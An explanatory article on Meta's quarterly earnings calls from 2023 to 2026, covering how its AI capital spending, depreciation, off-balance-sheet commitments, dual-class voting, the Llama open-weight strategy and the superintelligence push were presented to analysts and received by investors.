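# Meta's quarterly earnings calls and what they show about its AI strategy

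## What an earnings call is and how to read Meta's spending figures

An earnings call is a conference call in which a listed company's executives present its latest financial results and answer questions from stock analysts. Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, holds one every three months. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, and Susan Li, its chief financial officer, are the main speakers. Advertising brought in $196 billion of Meta's $201 billion of revenue in 2025, and the company is spending a rising share of that revenue on artificial intelligence: data centres, servers and the people who build the models. On the calls, Zuckerberg and Li tell investors how much Meta expects to spend and what they think it will get in return.

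### What Meta publishes, and in what order

Meta sets the date about two weeks ahead. On 14 January, for instance, Meta (2026) announced that it would release its fourth-quarter 2025 results on 28 January, after the stock market closed, and start the call at 4:30 p.m. New York time. The market closes at 4 p.m., so analysts have less than half an hour with the numbers before the call.

The press release comes first. Besides the financial tables, it has a section headed "CFO Outlook Commentary", which gives Meta's forecasts for revenue, expenses and capital expenditure. These forecasts are called guidance and are usually ranges.

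A member of Meta's finance or investor-relations staff then opens the call, introduces the speakers and reads a legal warning. Zuckerberg and Li follow with scripted remarks, Zuckerberg mostly on products and strategy and Li on the results and guidance. Meta also publishes the scripts as a separate document, as it did for its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026).

After the scripted remarks, Meta takes questions from what it calls "publishing equity research analysts", who work for banks, brokers and research firms and write reports on the stock for investors. Anyone can listen to the webcast, but journalists and ordinary shareholders can't ask questions.

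Later the same day, Meta holds a second, less noticed call without Zuckerberg. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Li and Chad Heaton, the vice president of finance, took questions from analysts at firms including UBS, Deutsche Bank and Cantor Fitzgerald. Analysts ask narrower questions on this call, such as how long Meta will rely on rented computing capacity or why a forecast range is so wide, and these are often more useful for understanding the spending.

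The last document is the quarterly report, or Form 10-Q, which is replaced after the fourth quarter by an annual report, Form 10-K. Meta must file these reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, whereas no law requires it to hold an earnings call. The filings contain figures missing from the press release. For example, the balance sheet in the January 2026 release lists "Commitments and contingencies" without an amount; the amounts are in the notes to the filings. In October 2026 Meta filed its 10-Q the day after the call. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) cites a legal reserve and $454.52 billion of spending commitments from that filing. Because it came out after the call, analysts had to wait three months for the next call to ask Zuckerberg about the spending commitments.

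### How firmly a forecast binds the company

The forecasts Meta gives on its earnings calls are hardly binding in law. Each call starts with a warning about what US securities law calls forward-looking statements, meaning anything about the future. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Heaton told listeners that actual results might differ materially from the forecasts and that Meta had no obligation to update them. The press release carries a longer warning that describes the forecasts as "only predictions". Since 1995, US law has shielded companies from most investor lawsuits over a failed forecast, as long as they label it as a forecast and attach a meaningful warning about the risks.

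Meta revises its annual forecasts during the year, and analysts watch each revision closely. In January, Meta (2026) forecast total expenses of $162–169 billion for the year. By July, Meta (2026) had raised the bottom of that range to $165 billion to include $2.4 billion of legal charges. Investors can learn from a change to the bottom of the range even when the top stays the same.

The width of a range is also informative. In January 2026 an analyst asked Li why the capital expenditure range was broader than usual. Li replied that the year was only four weeks in, that prices and supplies of servers, memory and storage were changing, and that much depended on the size and timing of leases Meta had yet to sign.

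Meta forecasts revenue only one quarter ahead, but analysts can often work out more. In its January release, Meta also said that operating income in 2026 would exceed 2025's $83.3 billion. For that to happen with the forecast expenses, revenue would have to reach at least $245–252 billion, which is $44–51 billion more than in 2025. On the follow-up call, Stephen Ju of UBS calculated the increase as "close to $50 billion" and asked Li how long such growth could last. Li declined to give a full-year revenue forecast.

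### The accounting terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers. Meta's figure includes principal payments on finance leases, which are leases that work much like buying an asset in instalments. Operating income is revenue minus costs and expenses, before interest and tax; divided by revenue, it gives the operating margin, 41% in 2025. Free cash flow is the cash from the business that remains after capex. Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life, so that each year's expenses include a slice of what the company paid earlier. (Amortisation does the same for intangible assets, and Meta reports the two together.)

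Meta's results for 2025 show how the terms fit together:

| Term | How the figure comes about | 2025, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | Revenue of 201.0 minus costs and expenses of 117.7 | 83.3 |
| Capex | Purchases of property and equipment of 69.7 plus finance-lease principal of 2.5 | 72.2 |
| Free cash flow | Cash from operations of 115.8 minus capex of 72.2 | 43.6 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | The year's slice of the cost of assets | 18.6 |

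Capex reduces free cash flow immediately but reduces operating income only later, through depreciation. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. In 2025, operating income rose by 20%, while free cash flow fell from $52.1 billion to $43.6 billion.

An invented example makes the delay easier to see. A company buys $55 billion of servers on 1 January, puts them to work the same day and expects them to last 5.5 years. The cash leaves in the first year. The expense is $10 billion a year for five years and $5 billion in the final half-year. So in year one, free cash flow is $55 billion lower than it would have been and operating income only $10 billion lower. Now let the company buy the same amount every January:

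| Year | Cash spent on servers, $ billion | Depreciation, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 10 |
| 2 | 55 | 20 |
| 3 | 55 | 30 |
| 4 | 55 | 40 |
| 5 | 55 | 50 |
| 6 | 55 | 55 |

In this example, the expense more than quintuples even though spending never rises. When a company increases its purchases every year, as Meta has been doing, depreciation lags further behind spending. Meta's depreciation in 2025 was about a quarter of its capex. The book value of its property and equipment grew from $121 billion to $176 billion that year, and most of that $176 billion has yet to be recorded as an expense. Meta (2025) warned investors in July of "a sharp acceleration in depreciation expense growth" the following year.

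The delay is longer than the table suggests, because depreciation starts only when an asset goes into use. Li said in January 2026 that much of the year's capex was for capacity that would not come online until 2027 or later.

The 5.5 years in the example is Meta's own estimate, which management can change. In a footnote to its January 2025 results release, Meta (2025) said it had raised the useful lives of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years and expected this to reduce depreciation for the year by about $2.9 billion. The latest annual report, for 2025, uses the same 5.5 years for most servers and network equipment, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The change moved no cash, but it added $1.00 to 2025 earnings per share, which came to $23.49. With the four-year life that Meta once used, annual depreciation on the $55 billion of servers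 in the example would be $13.75 billion instead of $10 billion. If servers go out of date sooner than Meta expects, it will have to record the rest of their cost as an expense early.

Analysts usually judge the AI spending by return on invested capital (ROIC), the profit a company earns relative to the money it has put in. Servers that cost $55 billion and earn $5.5 billion a year after depreciation return 10%. It is hard to work out how much Meta's servers earn, because nobody outside the company can see which advertising revenue came from which server. Li said on the follow-up call that Meta itself can measure the expected return on a single project reasonably well but is less sure of the combined return on all its projects.

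### What the capex figure leaves out

Capex is a poor measure of Meta's AI spending, though it is the number most often quoted for it. It is too broad because it also covers Meta's core business of apps and advertising. In January 2026 Meta attributed the year's increase to both that business and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division it formed in mid-2025, without saying how much was due to each. Capex is also too narrow, because AI researchers' pay counts as an ordinary expense and three other kinds of spending enter capex late or never.

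Capex does not include rented cloud capacity. When Meta runs its AI on another company's servers, it records the cost as an expense as it uses the service. Li said Meta rents mainly to get capacity sooner. By her account, Meta's own data centres give it more control over the design, more efficiency and a secure long-term supply, but a cloud provider with machines already installed can supply compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models) within the year. Shifting spending from building to renting makes capex look smaller and lowers operating income sooner.

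Then there are signed contracts for things that Meta has not yet received. The 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026 has a note, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), in which Meta puts these under three headings:

- leases that have not yet begun, for data centres and network infrastructure, some of which start as late as 2036 and run for up to 30 years;
- non-cancelable commitments, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, data centres and consumer hardware;
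- a conditional obligation to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, which shrinks if the provider finds other customers.

Long-term energy contracts with no minimum volume come on top and are in none of these totals.

The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) that Meta's October 2026 filing listed $355.7 billion of leases not yet begun and $454.5 billion of non-cancelable commitments, each nearly double the figure six months earlier. Conditional cloud purchases bring the total to about $825 billion. The long-term debt on Meta's balance sheet was about $81 billion.

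Adding the $825 billion in commitments to the capex forecasts would double-count some spending, because part of the $825 billion will become capex as Meta takes delivery, and part will become cloud bills and rent. The commitments are more useful for judging how serious Meta is about its guidance, since it can lower a capex forecast at the next call but generally cannot get out of a non-cancelable contract.

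Data centres owned through joint ventures are the hardest to trace. An outside investor puts up most of the money, a separate company builds and owns the site, and Meta rents it. The venture's construction spending stays out of Meta's capex, so a reader who follows only capex would not know that the data centre existed. Meta pays later, through lease payments spread over many years. It can even receive money at the start. Its 2025 cash flow statement lists $2.55 billion in "Proceeds from Venture distribution", which Meta rightly leaves out of its free cash flow.

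### Why shareholders cannot vote the spending down

Meta has two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting, Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares on 1 April 2026. He had 60.8% of all votes but owned about 13.5% of all shares.

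Shareholders vote on the directors, the auditor and proposals from other shareholders, but not on capex. At most companies, investors who dislike the spending could replace the directors who approve it, but at Meta they would need Zuckerberg's votes to do so.

For Meta's 2026 shareholder meeting, the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, proposed that Meta move to one vote per share, partly because of investor alarm over AI spending. The board opposed the proposal, arguing that having two classes of shares lets management focus on the long term, that various studies had found no harm to company performance from such structures, and that every director except Zuckerberg is independent. This is a fair case for patience with expensive projects, but directors' independence means less when one person's votes can elect or remove them.

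The proposal failed with 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results* from the newsletter corpgov. Holders of more than 92% of the voting power took part, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026). If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal, roughly three quarters or more of the other votes were in favour.

Analysts can press Zuckerberg and Li about the spending four times a year, and shareholders who remain unconvinced can sell. A falling share price puts some pressure on Meta because it makes raising money by issuing stock more expensive, but it does not threaten Zuckerberg's control. *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares* (Riley, 2026) describes the non-voting shares that Meta announced in October 2026, which would let the company raise capital without diluting his votes.

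## February 2023 to April 2025: open Llama models and the first spending increases

In February 2023 Meta was cutting back. Revenue had fallen for the third quarter in a row (CNN, 2023), and operating income was 38% lower in 2022 than in 2021. Meta had announced about 11,000 layoffs in November 2022. Zuckerberg called 2023 the "Year of Efficiency", and Meta's results release lowered the year's capex forecast from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion (Meta, 2023). The saving came from data centres, where Meta had cancelled several projects, written off $1.3 billion of assets and switched to a cheaper design that could handle both AI and other work. Meta also added $40 billion to its share buyback programme. Its shares rose nearly 20% in after-hours trading.

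In the call, reproduced in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Zuckerberg said he wanted Meta to lead in generative AI, which produces text and images, as well as in the older AI that picks posts and ads for each user. He also said that each generated image or chat reply cost cents or fractions of a cent, which was too much to offer free to billions of people.

### How AI became the reason to spend again

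Meta's capex forecasts kept falling until the summer of 2023 and rose at almost every call after that.

| Call | Year forecast | Capex guidance, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 2023 | 30–33 |
| April 2023 | 2023 | 30–33 |
| July 2023 | 2023 | 27–30 |
| October 2023 | 2024 | 30–35 |
| February 2024 | 2024 | 30–37 |
| April 2024 | 2024 | 35–40 |
| July 2024 | 2024 | 37–40 |
| October 2024 | 2024 | 38–40 |
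| January 2025 | 2025 | 60–65 |
| April 2025 | 2025 | 64–72 |

Meta actually spent about $28 billion in 2023, $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025.

Meta began arguing for more spending while its forecasts were still flat. In April 2023, according to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), Li divided capex into ordinary computing, "core" AI for ranking posts and ads, and generative AI. Meta was getting more efficient at ordinary computing and could measure the return on core AI. She said any near-term increase would mostly go to generative AI, where the return was furthest off. The shares still rose 12% after hours, after results beat analysts' expectations. Zuckerberg now wanted to bring AI agents to billions of people. Fortune (2023) noted that nobody had used the term "AI agent" on any of Meta's 2022 calls.

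On Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), Li said the July cut to $27–30 billion came from savings on non-AI servers and from late projects and deliveries, which pushed some spending into 2024. The cut was therefore less of a retreat than the lower figure suggested. Zuckerberg said Meta had no good way to forecast demand for its new AI products and wanted the capacity in place in case they grew very quickly. This reasoning supports building before demand exists, but it also makes it hard to tell when Meta has built enough.

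By October, Meta planned to make AI its largest area of investment for 2024. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), Zuckerberg said he would move staff from other projects to AI to avoid adding many new jobs. The shares fell about 3% after hours that day, but in *Meta’s talk of uncertainty next year and ‘volatility in the macro landscape’*, Barinka (2023) attributed the fall to Li's caution about advertising revenue.

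In February 2024, Zuckerberg said on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024) that he had once thought Meta's products would need only some of the abilities AI researchers were working on. He now believed they required "full general intelligence", with models that could reason, plan, write code and remember. Meta expected to own about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips by the end of the year, and to have total computing power equal to 600,000 H100s. He added that the compute used to train the best language models had been growing roughly tenfold each year.

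He also described a lesson from Reels, Meta's short-video format. Meta had bought too few chips for it at first, so he then ordered enough for Reels and a possible second service of the same size. Meta had that spare capacity when generative AI arrived.

Li raised the top of the 2024 capex range by $2 billion on that call. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs said he could not find an earlier case of Meta raising the top of a range. The shares still jumped 20%, according to *Meta stock surges 20% as Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘year of efficiency’ becomes permanent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), but Meta had also announced its first dividend and another $50 billion of buybacks.

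### The business case for giving Llama away

Llama was the most visible product of this spending and was free for most users. Meta released the first version in February 2023 under a licence for non-commercial research, according to The Stack. Llama 2 followed in July and allowed commercial use. Meta calls the models open source, but "open-weight" is more exact because anyone can download the trained parameters, subject to the conditions in Meta's licence.

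Investors wondered why a company would spend billions on a model and then give it away. Zuckerberg answered in April 2023 and more fully in February 2024. His argument runs as follows:

1. Meta earns its money from apps and advertising. It keeps the code of those products to itself and has long published the infrastructure underneath, such as PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI.
2. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing, so they have a reason to keep their software proprietary. Meta had no cloud business to undercut.
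3. Outside developers who use Llama find its faults and make it cheaper to run, and Meta can adopt their improvements.
4. If enough companies build on Llama, it becomes an industry standard. New inventions then fit Meta's systems from the start, and shared use can lower costs, as it did with the server designs Meta published through the Open Compute Project.
5. Researchers like to work on systems that everyone uses, so openness helps Meta hire them.
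6. Little is lost, because other open models would exist anyway and competitors lack Meta's data and its apps.

There was early evidence for the third step. In July 2023 Zuckerberg cited quantization, a technique that stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on smaller machines. Outside developers had used it to make the first Llama far more efficient. He hoped for "quite a big savings" in Meta's own infrastructure, but gave no figure. Meta's rising capex doesn't refute him, since spending might have been even higher without the outside help. But without a figure or a way to make that comparison, shareholders could never check the savings, which were the benefit they were most likely to care about.

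The evidence on the fourth step is mixed. Zuckerberg reported more than 30 million Llama downloads in a single month in 2023, which shows that the model was popular but not that the industry had standardised on it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published smaller versions, some built on Llama and others on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Llama had become a common base for other developers' work, but they could easily switch to another model.

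The effect on recruitment is harder to judge, because nobody knows who would have joined Meta if it had been more secretive. But publishing a famous model also made its creators attractive to others. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the first Llama paper, left in 2023 and co-founded Mistral AI, a French competitor that also released open-weight models.

The claim about cloud computing was true at the time, and Meta reflected it in the Llama 2 licence by requiring the largest companies to get a separate agreement. Zuckerberg said in July 2023 that if Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama, Meta should get part of the revenue. Li immediately cautioned analysts not to expect a separate line of revenue from it.

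Constellation Research's *Meta Q2 strong, tightens capital expenditure range* (2024) drew the same connection from outside the company, arguing that Meta could promote open models partly because it had no need to sell generative AI directly. This case for openness held only as long as advertising could pay for the models. Once Zuckerberg began to talk about charging people for larger models, as he did in April 2024, giving the largest ones away meant giving up potential revenue. Meta backed away from full openness after mid-2025.

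### The April 2024 call

Meta's revenue grew by 27% in the first quarter of 2024, and its net income more than doubled, to $12.4 billion. Its shares still fell about 11% the day after it reported these results.

On Meta's *First Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), Li raised the year's capex range from $30–37 billion to $35–40 billion and said that spending would rise again in 2025. Zuckerberg said that Meta's investment would grow "meaningfully before we make much revenue" from some of the new products. He expected this to last several years and warned that Meta's shares had often been volatile while it was expanding a product that didn't yet make money. He gave Reels, Stories and the move of Facebook's News Feed to mobile phones as examples.

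Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked what had changed in three months. Zuckerberg pointed to Llama 3, which Meta had released the week before. With Llama 2, he had expected good models that would improve Meta's social products. After Llama 3, he believed Meta could become the leading AI company in the world. So a technical result had prompted the spending increase, before Meta had firm figures on how people were using the new assistant.

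Sheridan asked how long and how deep the investment cycle would be. Zuckerberg said that Meta usually spends a couple of years building up a product before focusing on revenue, and that a new product can reduce income at first by drawing people away from places with more advertising. Meta launched Reels in 2020 and did not announce until October 2023 that it had stopped reducing total advertising revenue. The comparison only partly supports his case for patience, because Reels gave Meta another place to put a kind of advertising it already sold, whereas nobody yet knew how an AI assistant would make money.

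Zuckerberg told Ross Sandler of Barclays that Meta could make money from AI by putting advertising into conversations with its assistant or by charging for larger models and more compute. He thought the nearest opportunity was AI that answers customers for businesses in WhatsApp and Messenger, which he expected to take longer than a quarter or two but less than five years. He had explained in 2023 that shops in Thailand and Vietnam already sold a great deal by chat because labour was cheap enough to have people replying, and that AI could make this affordable elsewhere.

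Justin Post of Bank of America asked about returns on capital. Li separated "core AI", where better recommendations and advertising were already raising revenue, from "strategic bets" such as generative AI, which were at a much earlier stage. Meta was designing its systems so that it could move computing capacity between the two. This gives shareholders some protection, because chips bought for a disappointing chatbot can still rank advertisements. The amount of protection depends on how many more chips the advertising business can profitably use, which Li did not estimate.

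Meta's revenue forecast, like its capex, disappointed investors that day. Value the Markets' *Meta more than doubles Q1 profit but revenue guidance pulls shares down* (2024) reported that the forecast for the next quarter was $36.5–39 billion, with a midpoint about 1% below what analysts expected. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, called the results a "stark warning" for other companies about to report.

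### The comparison with the metaverse

Investors had already seen Zuckerberg spend heavily on a distant goal. Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses and develops the virtual worlds he calls the metaverse, had an operating loss of $13.7 billion in 2022 and about $16 billion in 2023. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day in October 2022, after Meta forecast higher costs.

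On the February 2024 call, Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked whether AI would take less time than the metaverse, for which Meta had spoken of a ten-year wait. In April, Post asked whether Meta could pay for some of its AI work with metaverse money. Zuckerberg replied that Meta was shifting resources to AI in many parts of the company and that more of Reality Labs' work now served AI. He cited the Ray-Ban smart glasses, which had sold well with a voice assistant and no display. But he would not give up the long-term hardware projects, so AI spending came on top of the Reality Labs losses.

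The cost of the metaverse was easier for investors to see than the cost of AI. Reality Labs spends mainly on staff and research, which counted toward its loss each quarter. In 2023 Meta said that substantially all of its capex went to the apps business, and much of the cost of its AI servers had yet to appear as depreciation. AI was also already improving the advertising business. Reality Labs had no comparable benefit to show, and in the first quarter of 2024 it lost $3.8 billion on revenue of $440 million.

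### DeepSeek and the 2025 budget

The next increase was much larger. In July 2024, Zuckerberg said that training Llama 4 would probably take almost ten times the compute of Llama 3 (Fortune, 2024). On 24 January 2025, he announced capex of $60–65 billion for the year, at least 50% more than in 2024.

DeepSeek had released R1 four days earlier. The open-weight model came close to the best American ones and, by DeepSeek's account, had cost far less to develop. On 27 January technology shares plunged, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value. Investors asked why Meta needed $60 billion if a small team could do this cheaply. The most quoted cost, about $5.6 million, covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on, not earlier research or the purchase of the chips, so it was a poor guide to what Meta should spend.

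Meta's call came two days after the plunge. Zuckerberg said it was "probably too early" for a firm view of what DeepSeek meant for Meta's plans, Fortune (2025) reported. He still expected heavy investment in infrastructure to be an advantage. Newer models gave better answers when they used more compute on each question, so cheaper training might shift the demand for chips from building models to running them. Meta also had billions of users to serve. Zuckerberg said that Meta would adopt some of DeepSeek's techniques and that the world would settle on one open standard, which should be American.

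DeepSeek supported part of his case for openness, because Meta got useful improvements from outside for free. But it weakened another part, because those improvements came from a competitor whose open model was now better than Llama, and Meta could have studied them even if it had never released a model itself.

Meta's shares rose more than 2% after hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta crushes Wall Street’s profit targets as Zuckerberg dismisses DeepSeek threat* (2025), and in *Meta Earnings*, Khan (2025) of the research firm Morningstar raised the estimate of their value. Yet the midpoint of the new revenue forecast was about 2.5% below the average estimate that Fortune (2025) cited, a bigger shortfall than in April 2024, and the rise in capex was bigger too. This time, investors had known the capex figure for five days and had seen another year in which advertising grew quickly alongside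 the spending. The April 2024 fall therefore probably had more to do with surprise than with the amount of spending.

### Llama 4 and the April 2025 call

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. To promote Maverick, it cited a high score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released. That version ranked second, but the downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Many developers also found the models worse than their published test scores suggested. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed early technical problems at the services running them and denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions.

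This weakened Zuckerberg's April 2024 argument that the quality of Llama 3 justified higher spending. On 30 April Meta (2025) nevertheless raised its capex range to $64–72 billion, citing additional data centres for AI and more expensive hardware. In the same release it warned that a European Commission decision on its advertising model could significantly reduce its European revenue as early as the third quarter.

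Zuckerberg now based the case for investing in AI on five opportunities: better advertising, more engaging apps, business messaging, the Meta AI assistant and AI devices. He said Meta did not need to succeed in all of them to earn a good return. Only the first two were already adding much revenue, and neither depended on Llama being the best model available. First-quarter revenue had grown by 16%, and the shares rose about 4% the next day.

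## July 2025 to January 2026: superintelligence and building capacity early

In an internal memo on 30 June 2025, two months after the April call, Zuckerberg placed Meta's AI work in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). According to Fortune (2025), MSL combined the Llama teams, the AI product teams, Meta's older research group FAIR and a new unit for the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI, became Meta's chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software-hosting site GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research.

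The hiring was expensive. Nusca (2025) reported in *How Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's approach to AI* that Wang joined Meta as part of a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI. Zuckerberg's memo named 11 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and there were rumours of $100 million pay offers. None of this spending counts as capex. The Scale AI stake was part of $15.1 billion that Meta put into unlisted companies that quarter, when its free cash flow was $8.5 billion.

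### Superintelligence enters the prepared remarks

Zuckerberg opened Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), on 30 July, by saying that superintelligence, which he defined as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, was "now in sight". As evidence, he said Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. Meta's goal was "personal superintelligence", which each person could direct towards their own aims.

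When Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked what Zuckerberg had learned in recent months, Zuckerberg gave the example of teams at Meta that had adapted Llama 4 to build autonomous agents to improve Facebook's recommendation algorithm. This was happening in low volume, and he wasn't sure it had contributed much to the quarter. It is weak evidence of self-improvement, because the agents improved a different system and Zuckerberg did not say that they had improved Llama itself.

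Zuckerberg gave Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley a more theoretical reason to work on self-improvement, since an AI meant to be smarter than people cannot learn only from people. He also explained the unusual hiring. Hundreds or thousands of engineers can work on Instagram's ranking system at once, each testing a small part, but for research on superintelligence he wanted the smallest group that could "hold the whole thing in their head". Such a group needs exceptional people, and he hoped to attract them by offering more compute per researcher than they could get elsewhere, so recruitment was part of the case for the capex. He promised them Prometheus, a data-centre cluster of more than one gigawatt due in 2026, and Hyperion, which could grow to five gigawatts over several years.

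Meta narrowed its 2025 capex forecast from $64–72 billion to $66–72 billion. The midpoint was about $30 billion more than it spent in 2024, and Meta expected a similar increase in 2026. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan took this to mean that capex could exceed $100 billion in 2026. Li told him that Meta would pay for a large share itself but was looking for financial partners to help develop data centres. She also told Justin Post of Bank of America that generative AI would not be a meaningful source of revenue in 2025 or 2026.

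The shares still rose 11.5% after hours, according to Fortune (2025). Advertising had done much better than expected. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) put revenue at $47.5 billion, above the $44.8 billion analysts expected, and the midpoint of Meta's forecast for the next quarter was about 6% above their estimate. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Stratechery's *Facebook is Dead; Long Live Meta*, reported that Meta had left the top of its capex range unchanged for the first time that year.

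### A more conditional commitment to open models

Anmuth also asked whether the pursuit of superintelligence had changed Zuckerberg's views on open source. Zuckerberg said his thinking had not "particularly changed". Meta had always released some models and kept others private, and he expected it to keep releasing leading ones. But he gave two reasons for holding some back: the largest models were becoming impractical for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors, and models close to superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

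On the morning of the earnings call, Zuckerberg published a memo, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, saying that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, contrasted this with Zuckerberg's essay of the previous year, which called open source necessary for a positive AI future. Even in 2024, though, he had said on a podcast that a significant change in what AI could do might make open release unsafe. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reported that on the call he acknowledged a possible shift but played it down.

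In the memo, Zuckerberg gave only safety as a reason for caution, but on the call he also gave analysts a commercial reason. That reason weakens his original case for open Llama models, which relied on outside developers improving them. If only a few rivals can run Meta's largest models, Meta can expect less of that help.

He still praised open-source AI in his prepared remarks in October 2025. In January 2026 he left it out of them.

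### The argument for building early

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), on 29 October, Zuckerberg explained why Meta should build more capacity than it could be sure of needing. Some people expected superintelligence within a few years, he said, and others in five years, seven years or longer. He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" and described three cases:

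1. Superintelligence comes soon, and Meta has the compute to take advantage of it.
2. It comes later, and Meta uses the extra compute to improve its apps and advertising.
3. At worst, Meta has built too much, so it slows construction and grows into what it has.

For the first case to work, Meta needs a model at or near the frontier as well as the compute to run it. Building such a model requires compute, but compute alone hasn't been enough. Llama 4 disappointed developers in a year when Meta spent $72 billion on capex, and *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) described Meta as having fallen behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The timing also has to be right, because if superintelligence takes seven years, the servers Meta bought in 2025 will be past their expected life of 5.5 years, though the buildings and power connections would still be useful.

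The second case depends on how much more compute the advertising business can use at a profit. Zuckerberg said that Meta kept building for what it thought were aggressive assumptions and then finding that it needed more. He called the core business "compute-starved". Some evidence for this came from a new ad-ranking model that Meta was testing, which used more compute and data than earlier ones and had raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers pay for) on Instagram by more than 2%. Meta was selling about $50 billion of advertising a quarter, so even small gains were valuable.

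But a shortage shows only that the next batch of chips would be useful, and Meta was planning to add tens of billions of dollars' worth. Li told Nowak that MSL's needs were growing fastest, so advertising would have to use a lot of extra capacity if MSL turned out not to need its share. On Meta's follow-up call in January, she cautioned that the returns on additional advertising projects might fall off faster than Meta thought.

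In October, Anmuth asked how Meta weighed the spending against earnings and free cash flow, and whether it had a target for its cash balance. Li said Meta had no specific targets to share. Zuckerberg conceded that Meta could "overshoot", but said outsiders came to it almost every week asking to buy compute or use its models through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software call a model), which gave it another use for spare capacity. In July, by contrast, Li had said that Meta wasn't really thinking about outside customers, and Zuckerberg had argued that it would earn much more by using its chips itself. Renting out compute would protect Meta less if the spare capacity resulted from slow AI progress, because other companies would probably have too much as well and rental prices would fall.

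Zuckerberg said that in the worst case, Meta would have built a couple of years too early and there would be "some loss and depreciation" until it grew into the capacity. He did not put a figure on the loss, but the invented example of $55 billion of servers gives a rough idea. If the servers sat idle for two years after installation, Meta would record $20 billion of depreciation without getting any use from them, and only 3.5 years of their expected life would remain. If the price of equivalent computing power also halved in those two years, Meta could have waited and spent $27.5 billion on new servers with a full 5.5 years ahead of them.

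Meta could afford such a mistake, since the $10 billion of yearly depreciation is about an eighth of its 2025 operating income. Missing a major change in technology could cost it far more, which is the best part of Zuckerberg's argument for building early. The argument is stronger for sites and power connections, which take years to arrange and last a long time, than for servers, which arrive sooner and age quickly. Li had made a similar distinction in July, when she said that Meta had to build data-centre shells and networks in advance but would order servers, the largest part of capex, as it needed them. Keeping closely to that plan would reduce Meta's loss in the worst case.

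The worst case also assumes that Meta can slow down, but its non-cancelable contracts make that harder. Li said Meta was trying to stay flexible by preparing sites it could finish quickly when needed and by sharing costs with partners. In its joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for the Louisiana data centre, for example, Meta would pay 20% of the remaining construction costs, in line with its ownership stake.

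### Why the shares fell in October

Meta raised the bottom of its 2025 capex range that day, to $70–72 billion, and said capex growth in dollars would be "notably larger" in 2026. Since capex rose by about $33 billion in 2025, this implied more than $105 billion in 2026. Meta also said total expenses would grow at a significantly faster rate in 2026 than in 2025.

Meta's shares fell 8% after hours and more than 11% the next day, according to CNBC reporting cited in PetaPixel's *Meta Stock Had Its Worst Day In Three Years* (2025). Over four days they lost almost 17%, or $307 billion of market value, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

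Meta's revenue for the quarter grew by 26% to $51.2 billion, about $1.8 billion more than analysts expected. Net income fell by 83% to $2.7 billion because of a one-time, non-cash tax charge of almost $16 billion. *Meta revenue soars, but so do AI expenses* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its own capex forecast to $91–93 billion the same evening, and its shares rose 5%. So investors weren't rejecting AI spending in general. Alphabet rents computing power to other companies through Google Cloud, whose revenue had grown by 34%, and Meta had no such business.

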